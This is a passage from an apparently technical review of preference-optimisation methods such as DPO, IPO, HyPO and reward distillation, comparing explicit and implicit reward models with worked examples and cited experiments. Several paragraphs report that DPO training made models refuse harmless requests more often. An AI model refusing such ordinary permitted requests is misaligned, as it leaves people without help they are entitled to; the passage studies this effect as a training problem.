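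In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept, so the method discards most of the dataset. DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models also caused no displacement. Choosing more distinct responses before labelling may therefore be a better use of money than filtering afterwards.

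A fall in the chosen response's probability can even be desirable. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the dataset may contain only mediocre responses, so a good policy should write something else. Suppose the three responses in the first table have quality 2 (chosen), 1 (rejected) and 3 (unseen), and that training raises each logit in proportion to quality. At a margin of 2.30, the probabilities are 0.164, 0.016 and 0.820. These are almost the same as policy R's, but here DPO has correctly extrapolated from one comparison to a better response. The loss and the fall in the chosen response's probability look the same in both cases, so developers have to read what the policy writes to tell them apart.

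### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examine a different weakness, which appears even for the two responses in a labelled pair. They start from a general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

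Here $\mu$ is a fixed distribution of responses to compare against, $\eta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $\Psi$ is a non-decreasing function. DPO corresponds to setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log(q/(1-q))$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward between the two responses.

The log-odds of winning grow quickly as the probability nears 1. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 does. If 99% of judges prefer one response to another, the optimal policy multiplies the preferred response's odds over the other by 99 when the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, but only by 1.6 when $\beta$ is 10. If all judges prefer it, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite KL penalty can keep the optimal odds finite.

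Few responses would be preferred by every judge, but most pairs have only one label, which can't show whether other judges would disagree. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against confusing one person's choice with a preference that everybody shares. Given a single label, the logistic loss is the same in both cases.

IPO, the method with the squared loss, replaces the log-odds with the probability, $\Psi(q)=q$. The reward of a response is then its average chance of beating a response from $\mu$, so it is bounded between 0 and 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that this bound keeps the implicit reward from outweighing the KL penalty, which an unbounded reward can do.

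The fixed target in IPO's loss follows from this objective. Suppose $\mu$ picks two responses equally often and the first always beats the second. A response ties with itself, so the first one's reward is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$ and the second one's is 0.25. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\eta}$ and rescales. The difference between the two log-ratios is therefore

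$$\frac{0.75-0.25}{\eta}=\frac{1}{2\eta}.$$

IPO's squared loss trains the difference in log-ratios towards a finite target set by $\eta$. With $\eta$ at 0.5, the target is 1, and the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one rise by a factor of 2.7 even if every judge agrees. With $\eta$ at 0.05, the target is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. The policy's movement is therefore finite but can still be large.

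*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets one target for all pairs, which pushes too hard on pairs of nearly equal quality and too little on pairs with a clear winner. This fairly describes training with one label per pair. When a pair has several labels and they disagree, the fitted value falls below the target.

Another objection is that IPO doesn't control how much probability goes to unseen responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference ratio, but doesn't keep the probabilities themselves near their reference values. With $\eta$ at 0.5, a policy with probabilities of 0.080, 0.030 and 0.890 has an IPO loss of almost zero, even though it produces the unseen response as often as R does. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues observed displacement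 with IPO too.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes part of the evidence that IPO's target helps, a small synthetic test with a fixed set of actions in which DPO was prone to overfit and IPO avoided it. In a larger comparison on language models, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that IPO preserved helpfulness and rarely caused models to refuse harmless requests. But limiting how far training can move the policy also limits what training can achieve, and IPO made the models only slightly safer. DPO made them much safer but also led to more needless refusals and poorer answers.

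### Whether an explicit reward model has the same fault

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) presents IPO as a remedy for overfitting in both DPO and RLHF, since both rely on the Bradley-Terry model. This is right in principle, because an explicit reward model, like DPO, has no finite optimum when fitted to one-sided labels.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues nevertheless expect RLHF to be less affected in practice. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports their argument that removing the learned reward function also removes an important source of regularisation. A reward model that does not fit its labels perfectly gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty works as intended.

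DPO training, like reward-model training, can stop before it fits the labels perfectly. Suppose reward-model training stops when the chosen response's reward is 4 higher than the rejected one's. With $\beta$ at 1, the second stage of RLHF then multiplies the chosen response's odds over the rejected one by $e^4$, about 55. Stopping DPO training at a margin of 4 with the same $\beta$ raises the odds by the same factor. For the labelled pair, stopping early therefore limits the change in odds equally in both methods.

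RLHF and DPO differ in how they treat responses outside the preference pairs. RLHF's second stage calculates the KL penalty over all the responses the policy generates and balances it against their rewards. Early stopping in DPO fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and leaves the rest of the probability wherever the updates happened to move it.

### Coverage of what the policy might write

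Song and colleagues formalize this difference in a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy might produce. They assume that the dataset's responses come from the reference policy, that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true rewards are bounded.

Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy under consideration, no response is more than $C$ times as likely as under the reference policy:

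$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

If the policy can be any distribution, it can put all its probability on a single response, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. For the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{113}$. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and the constant may depend on that divergence.

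Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. They also prove that when coverage is only partial, a DPO-trained policy can have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

RLHF estimates its KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy starts to generate a response that is very rare under the reference policy, that response appears in the samples with a large log-ratio, and the penalty rises. The DPO loss does not evaluate that response unless it is in the dataset.

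This protection depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy writes the chosen and rejected responses about half the time each and an unseen one once in a million samples. RLHF would make the unseen response as likely as the chosen one only if the reward model overrated it by about $13.1\,\beta$. That is a huge error when $\beta$ is 1, but when $\beta$ is 0.1 it is 1.3, which is quite possible. Song and colleagues note that limiting the KL divergence is not enough on its own, because the constant for local coverage can grow exponentially with that divergence.

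*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains the theorem by noting that good responses missing from the dataset have no gradient signal. They have no direct signal, but the displacement experiments show that their probabilities can still change substantially, because training on other responses updates the same weights. Poor coverage is therefore dangerous because the probabilities of unseen responses, good and bad, change for reasons unrelated to their quality.

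Song and colleagues' remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It adds a KL penalty, estimated on samples from the current policy, to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The samples need no labels or reward model. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.126 for policy P and 0.211 for R, so they are no longer tied. Song and colleagues report that HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and a lower KL divergence. It also did better on general chat benchmarks. These results suggest that some of RLHF's advantage comes from sampling, which a direct method can adopt without a reward model. However, the penalty can only pull the policy back towards the reference policy, and does not measure whether an unseen response is good.

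### How often trained policies rank pairs correctly

A policy with a low loss can still give a rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher probability. The accuracy of the implicit reward is based on log-ratios instead, but a policy generates text from its probabilities.

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of openly available models trained with DPO or RLHF, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Accuracy was below 60% on most common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, it was between 40% and 42%, or between 53% and 54% after adjusting for response length.

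They compared these figures with the accuracy of a perfectly optimised policy. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefer the chosen response, that policy's odds of producing it over the rejected one are the reference model's odds multiplied by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$.

For most of the models and values of $\beta$, this optimum would rank well over 90% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly. That figure is probably too high. With only a few judges per pair, a unanimous vote is common even when opinion is divided. Chen and colleagues replaced shares of 100% with a number just below it, and for those pairs the formula predicts an enormous change in the odds and almost always a correct ranking.

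Their own training runs are stronger evidence because they controlled the data. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's preference data and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked incorrectly. Most of the fall in the loss came from larger margins on pairs already ranked correctly.

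A short theorem shows that the trained policy ranks a pair correctly only if its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the log-odds by which the reference policy favours the rejected response. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 10, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313. For the much larger values of $c$ that Yang and colleagues found to be common, it has to fall almost to zero.

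A wrong ranking doesn't prove that training failed, because the KL penalty or a difference in length can also cause one. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

Early in DPO training on Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy rose together with win rate, as judged by a GPT-4-based evaluator. As the policy moved further from the reference policy, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept decreasing. A developer who watched only that loss would have continued training and made the model's answers worse.

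### Remedies that change the loss

A simple way to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely is to add a term to the loss that rewards its probability, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_c\mid x)$. Without the weight $\lambda$, this term is 0.32 for policy P and 2.30 for R, so it favours P. SLiC-HF already includes such a term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, RRHF, that combines a ranking loss over several responses with supervised training on the best one. RRHF still uses a reward model to rank the responses.

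In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering by CHES score raised them more. When the chosen response is only the better of two bad ones, the supervised term trains the policy to imitate a bad answer and works against the extrapolation that Song and colleagues describe.

Huang and colleagues (2024) instead change the penalty by adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. This replaces the log-ratio in DPO's score with the sum of the log-ratio and the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself. With $\beta$ at 1, the margin is then 3.94 for policy P and 2.53 for R, so P has the lower loss. The ratio grows much faster than its logarithm. Making a response 1,000 times as likely instead of 10 times as likely raises the log-ratio from 2.3 to 6.9 but the ratio from 10 to 1,000. The new penalty therefore heavily discourages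 large increases in the probability of rare responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, not every possible policy.

Fisch and colleagues (2024) proposed reward distillation to deal with margins that grow without limit. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, and even preferred responses can end up with almost no probability. Reward distillation first trains an explicit reward model, then fits the policy with a squared loss so that the policy's margin on each pair matches the difference between the reward model's scores. Like IPO, it gives the margin a finite target, but one that varies from pair to pair.

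The reward model can also score responses that no human compared. Suppose it scores the unseen response in the first table halfway between the other two, 1.15 below the chosen one. If $\beta$ is 1 and the policy must match both reward differences, only one policy fits, with probabilities of 0.795, 0.080 and 0.126. Distillation removes the ambiguity by bringing back the explicit reward model that DPO left out, so the accuracy of that model's scores limits the quality of the policy.

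Two papers from 2026 work on the gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and $a_c$ and $a_r$ for the weights that the loss gives them. For a very small step, the chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate

$$a_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2-a_r\,(g_c\cdot g_r).$$

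A small gradient step changes the chosen response's log-probability at a rate of $a_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - a_r\,g_c\cdot g_r$, where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and $a_c$ and $a_r$ are their weights in the update. The first term raises the log-probability, and the second lowers it when the gradients point in similar directions, as they usually do. DPO sets $a_c=a_r$. If $g_r$ is 1.5 times as long as $g_c$ and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the rate is $1-1.2=-0.2$ (in units of $a_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2$), so the chosen response becomes less likely. In this example, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if $a_c/a_r$ is between 1.2 and 1.875.

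Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two weights so that $a_c/a_r$ equals the ratio of the gradient lengths, here 1.5, which is the midpoint of the permitted range on a logarithmic scale. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated DPO model's training had apparently collapsed, since it scored 11.7% on one multiple-choice benchmark where most of the other methods scored about 30%. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO trained normally, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3, and SimPO's result on Mistral-7B hardly changed. The method looks useful when training would otherwise fail, but there is little evidence that it helps in other cases.

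Keeping the chosen response's probability steady also doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that the rejected response loses. Policy Q gives the chosen response exactly its reference probability but generates the unseen response 56% of the time, up from 20%.

Suan, Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, takes the reference policy out of the preference term and adds a separate penalty for each response in the pair:

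$$\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

The penalty rises whenever a response's probability moves away from its reference value in either direction. Summed over the pair, it is 0.37 for policy P and 1.40 for policy R. In the reported tests, Suan came close to DPO's safety with fewer needless refusals and better answers. However, Suan's settings came from the study's own experiments, whereas DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a DPO variant that uses safety labels, ran with published defaults. A separate test over several values of $\beta$ on Llama 3.1 also favoured Suan over DPO and SafeDPO, which makes the comparison somewhat more convincing.

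### Tests on newer models

Most of these findings come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Razin and colleagues used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to study displacement, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on models of the Llama 2 generation. Song and colleagues' coverage results are mainly theorems, which do not depend on a model's age, but their experiments also date from 2024. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* appeared in 2026 and again reports that the probabilities of chosen responses fall, but the newest model it tests is Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024.

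Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments come closest to a retest. They include two models from 2025, Qwen-3 and OLMo-3-7B, and the averages over all models show the needless refusals and weaker answers that DPO can cause. But Cherednichenko and Klypa plot the probabilities of the chosen responses only for Gemma-2, a 2024 model. DPO and SafeDPO lowered those probabilities markedly. Displacement may well explain the newer models' poorer answers too, but the published curves don't cover those models.

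## How well explicit and implicit reward models rank unseen responses

Some developers use a DPO policy's implicit reward to label new responses for another round of training, and reward model benchmarks include both DPO policies and explicit reward models. Both uses depend only on how well the implicit reward ranks responses, regardless of what text the policy generates.

A fair comparison trains both models on the same preference pairs, with the same logistic loss and starting network, so they differ only in how they compute the score. The usual measure is accuracy on held-out pairs. A tie counts as half correct, so guessing gives 50%.

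### A final state or a sum over tokens

An explicit reward model scores a response as $w\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the network's final state and the weights $w$ are the same for every response. Two responses that produce similar final states therefore get similar scores, even if they have no words in common.

The implicit reward adds up one term per token. Write $h_t$ for the internal state just before token $y_t$ and $w_v$ for the vector that belongs to token $v$, so that the token's logit is $w_v\cdot h_t$. Then

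$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_t\Big[w_{y_t}\cdot h_t-\log\sum_v e^{w_v\cdot h_t}\Big]-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

An implicit reward model scores each token using that token's own weight vector. It doesn't use the hidden state that follows the finished response, so the last token affects the score only through its own vector.

### Comparisons on the same data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that explicit reward models ranked responses more accurately than implicit ones, mainly on unfamiliar data. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on the training dataset and in more than 90% on the other datasets. Across all the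 tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was less accurate by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at worst.

When Gemma-7B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model on held-out pairs from the same data (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on the other five datasets (66.3% to 68.3%). Lin and colleagues also tested one change at a time. The explicit model was more accurate both when they kept the prompts but took responses from a different model and when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts but tested on summaries of news articles.

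One exception was a Gemma-2B model trained on votes from the Chatbot Arena website. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, it scored 60.1% with the implicit reward and 56.3% with the explicit one. With the other two training sets, the explicit reward led by 6 to 7 points.

Lin and colleagues also trained the two types on different schedules, with one pass over the data for the explicit models and two passes at a fifth of the learning rate for the implicit ones. They chose each schedule for its accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. This gave each type a good chance of doing well on familiar data, but it means the two types differed in more than how they score responses.

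The gap affected the policy's performance when the rewards were used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a Gemma-2B policy, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of the policy's responses. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

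Unlike an explicit reward model, DPO's reward sums the policy's log-probabilities over tokens and subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. To separate the effects of these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind of reward model, whose score is the policy's log-probability with no reference term. All three started from the same Pythia checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons of summaries. The explicit model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the log-probability model and then DPO's reward, so the sum over tokens and the reference term each reduced accuracy.

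Swamy and colleagues then used the three rewards for best-of-N selection, in which a policy generates N summaries and the reward model selects one. As N grew, the win rates of the selected summaries ended up in the same order. DPO's implicit reward could still improve on the DPO policy's ordinary output by selecting among its samples, but the explicit model selected better summaries.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues found a gap on pairs of the same kind as the training data, so unfamiliar data cannot fully explain it. They propose that the reward function is often simpler than the optimal policy and therefore easier to learn from the same preference data.

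### How one training step changes other scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, propose that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular tokens in a response. They first calculate how one gradient step on a preference pair changes the score of another response. To simplify the formulas, they train only the last layer of the network, which is the weight vector $w$ for the explicit model and the token vectors $w_v$ for the implicit one.

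For the explicit model, the change in the score of a new response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ is proportional to

$$h(x',y')\cdot\big(h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big).$$

The score rises if the new response's final state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's state than with the rejected one's. Wording affects the score only through these internal states, which capture much of a text's meaning, so a response that paraphrases the chosen one should also raise the score.

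The formula for the implicit reward compares every position in the new response with every position in the two training responses. Each comparison contributes the inner product of the internal states at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient. For token $a$ in the new response and token $b$ in a training response, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-p(a)-q(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where $p$ is the next-token distribution at $b$'s position and $q$ the one at $a$'s position. The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Contributions from the chosen response add to the score, and those from the rejected response subtract from it.

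The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same. When they differ, it tends to be negative if each token was likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the score of another response with the same meaning.

In this example, a prompt has a one-word answer, the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". A single entry in the explicit model's final state measures agreement. The table shows the effect of one step on four possible answers, omitting the factors common to each column of changes.

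| Answer | Probability | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Change in implicit reward | Agreement | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.24 | +0.60 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.40 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| no (rejected) | 0.1 | −0.24 | 1.16 | −1.40 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Both models learn to rank "yes" above "no". The explicit model also learns to rank "sure" above "nope", but the implicit reward falls by the same amount for both, so the implicit model's ranking of them doesn't change.

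### Tokens that appear in no training pair

The tie between "sure" and "nope" does not depend on the probabilities in the example. When each response is a single token, the normalising term cancels from the margin, so the loss depends only on the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. With the network frozen, training never changes the vector of a token that appears in no pair. The token's log-probability can still change, because the probabilities must sum to one, but it changes by the same amount for all such tokens.

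Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem, with three main assumptions:

- The network below the last layer stays fixed.
- Every response in the training data has exactly one token.
- Both types of reward model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.

They then train both types by gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate and test them on pairs of tokens that were absent from the training data. The implicit reward model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, even as its training loss goes to zero. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that a max-margin separator would, and possibly more. This separator is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1, as in a support vector machine.

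The guarantee for the explicit model thus depends on the internal states. If the states for agreement and disagreement were mixed together, the separator would rank new words badly, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

Freezing the network is also a strong assumption. In ordinary training the internal states change as well, which moves the logits of all tokens, including unseen ones. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, where training favoured "No" over "Never", this raised the probability of "Yes". The theorem therefore identifies a weakness of the implicit reward but doesn't show how large that weakness is in a real model. It also applies only to new responses. Razin and colleagues cite a result by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

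### Paraphrases of agreement and disagreement

To test the idea when all the weights are trained, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". Starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they trained both types of reward model on 80 prompts to prefer agreement. Both types then ranked the same answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts.

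The test replaced these answers with new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models again had an accuracy of 1.0. The implicit ones scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing: the implicit reward ranked disagreement above agreement almost every time. The theorem predicts ties, so it doesn't explain this reversal, but the answers' opening words may. Two of the four rejected answers in the training data begin with "My" and none of the chosen ones do, so training could have made "My" a less likely opening. Both reworded answers that agree begin with "My", and both that disagree begin with "I". If this is the cause, the experiment is still good evidence that implicit rewards rely on tokens, because the same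 opening did not have this effect on the explicit models, but most paraphrases would not reverse the ranking so completely.

### Six models on chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model once as an explicit reward model and once as an implicit one on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of math solutions from RewardMATH. Both types ended with training accuracy above 99%.

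Each test set had 200 pairs. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 reworded the held-out responses or translated them into French or Spanish, which changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. Other test sets covered different subjects. The table gives average accuracy over the six models.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
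| UltraFeedback | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row fits the theory best. After training on one set of mathematics pairs, the explicit models ranked another set almost perfectly, while the implicit models performed at close to chance.

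The results for reworded chat responses are less clear. The explicit models were more accurate (68.7% against 57.9%), but they had already led on the original responses. Rewording lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7. Translation into French changes nearly every word, yet it lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0. Razin and colleagues argue that the gap on the original test set has the same cause, because ordinary held-out responses already differ from the training responses mainly in wording. That is plausible, but it means that the reworded sets add little to the evidence from the original one.

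The size of the training set may also matter. With 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit models led by 10.6 points on held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues, who trained on about 100,000 pairs, found leads of 2.7 points for Gemma-2B and 2.6 for Gemma-7B, and no lead for Mistral-7B. The models and training settings differ, but the results are consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards do worse than explicit ones when labels are scarce.

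When the test prompts covered a different subject from the training data, the implicit reward models did as well as the explicit ones or better. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models scored 73.7% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, against 51.3% for the explicit models, and 83.0% against 75.4% on its code pairs. The two types tied on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models again scored higher on code, 74.0% against 60.4%, while both types scored below 50% on chat. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this result to future work.

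It is unclear how general this advantage is. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but on RewardBench's reasoning pairs their explicit Gemma-2B model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. In the table's averages, RewardBench's mathematics pairs account for most of the implicit models' lead after training on UltraFeedback, and for all of the explicit models' lead in the fifth row. Which type did better on these 200 pairs depended on the training data, so the averages are not good evidence that either type is better on new subjects.

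Razin and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. One is that an explicit model uses only the final state, whereas the implicit reward also uses earlier states, which may be misleading because the response is unfinished. But an explicit model that averaged all the states of a response showed the same pattern as an ordinary one. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward did not change the pattern either. This is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' finding that the reference term lowered accuracy but a gap remained without it. Another explanation is that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one, which Razin and colleagues argue against using a test on Hamiltonian cycles.

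A third type of reward model is a language model prompted with the question and the response and asked whether the answer is correct. The reward is the probability of the token "Yes". Like the implicit reward, it is computed from token probabilities, but only after the model has read the whole response. In the experiment on agreement, these models ranked the paraphrases perfectly. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 91.8% on the mathematics pairs, where implicit rewards scored 51.5%. The weakness of implicit rewards therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

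Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the two responses' explicit rewards differed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, and their implicit rewards by 0.81. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that small differences in reward slow reinforcement learning, so an implicit reward may be a weaker training signal even when it ranks responses as well as an explicit one.

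### A benchmark of requested styles

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user asks for. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses to the same task in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Which response is best depends on the prompt, because a language model wrote a prompt for each response that makes it the best of the four. The model also wrote two rewordings of each prompt.

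The best explicit model of comparable size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO. In picking the best of all four responses, the explicit model scored 49.2% and the implicit reward 31.1%, with 25% expected from guessing.

This comparison is not controlled, because the Skywork model builds on Qwen3-8B, the DPO policy builds on Llama 3.1, and they learned from different preference data. The explicit Tulu reward model is a closer match because it shares the DPO policy's backbone. It ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, which narrows the gap from 14.6 points to 7.3. But it and the DPO policy may still have been trained on different preference pairs or schedules. In addition, the DPO policy's developers wanted a good chatbot, so they had no need to choose $\beta$ or the length of training for accurate ranking.

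Zhou and Li also measured how often a model gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt. The two DPO policies did so for 59% and 56% of prompts, about as often as the Skywork model, at 58%. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues, whose argument concerns changes in the wording of responses. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, but it would rank exactly half of the pairs correctly, because every pair appears once in each order. The DPO policy's 55.4% is not far above that, so its implicit reward depended little on the style that the prompt requested. Length may be part of the reason, because the four responses often differ in length and a sum over tokens tends to grow with length whatever the prompt asks for.

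## Policies trained with and without a reward model, compared

An explicit reward model that ranks responses more accurately is useful to a developer only if it leads to a better policy. Comparing policies trained by RLHF with PPO and by offline DPO does not isolate the effect of the explicit reward model, because the two methods also differ in the sampling of new responses and in the optimiser, the rule that turns scored responses into policy updates.

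### The record up to 2024

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, DPO beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while PPO beat them 57% of the time. On dialogue, DPO did about as well as best-of-N selection with N = 128. The tests against PPO changed more than the optimiser, but PPO lost on sentiment even when it had the true reward, which suggests that the optimiser contributed to the difference.

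In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found that PPO needs large batches, normalised reward signals and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to programming contests. Again, the two methods differed in all three respects. The paper's best-known result compares its 34-billion-parameter PPO model with AlphaCode, an older and larger system, rather than with DPO. The PPO model scored 22.4% on a set of contest problems, against AlphaCode's 16.4%.

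A small synthetic experiment in the same paper is more informative about the cause. It had eight prompts, eight possible responses and preference pairs for only some of them. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model made much the same mistake, overrating uncovered responses. PPO's advantage here came from sampling those responses and incurring the KL penalty, which kept their probability low.

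Three other papers from 2024 made related comparisons. Ivison, Wang and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same preference data and found PPO ahead by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks, with all three differences present. Better preference data raised scores by up to 8 points. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training objectives as well as sampling. They found that sampling from the current policy helps, as does lowering the probability of bad responses, which DPO does. Tang, Guo and colleagues, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, focused on sampling. They found that online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence, whether or not the loss compared pairs, and that neither the coverage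 nor the quality of the offline data fully explained the gap.

### Refreshing the responses under one loss

The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, introduced at the start, best isolates the effect of sampling. Offline DPO scored 30 points lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval, although both used the same reward model. In the offline run, the starting model wrote the responses before training, and the reward model picked the best and worst of them. The lack of a reward model therefore cannot explain the gap.

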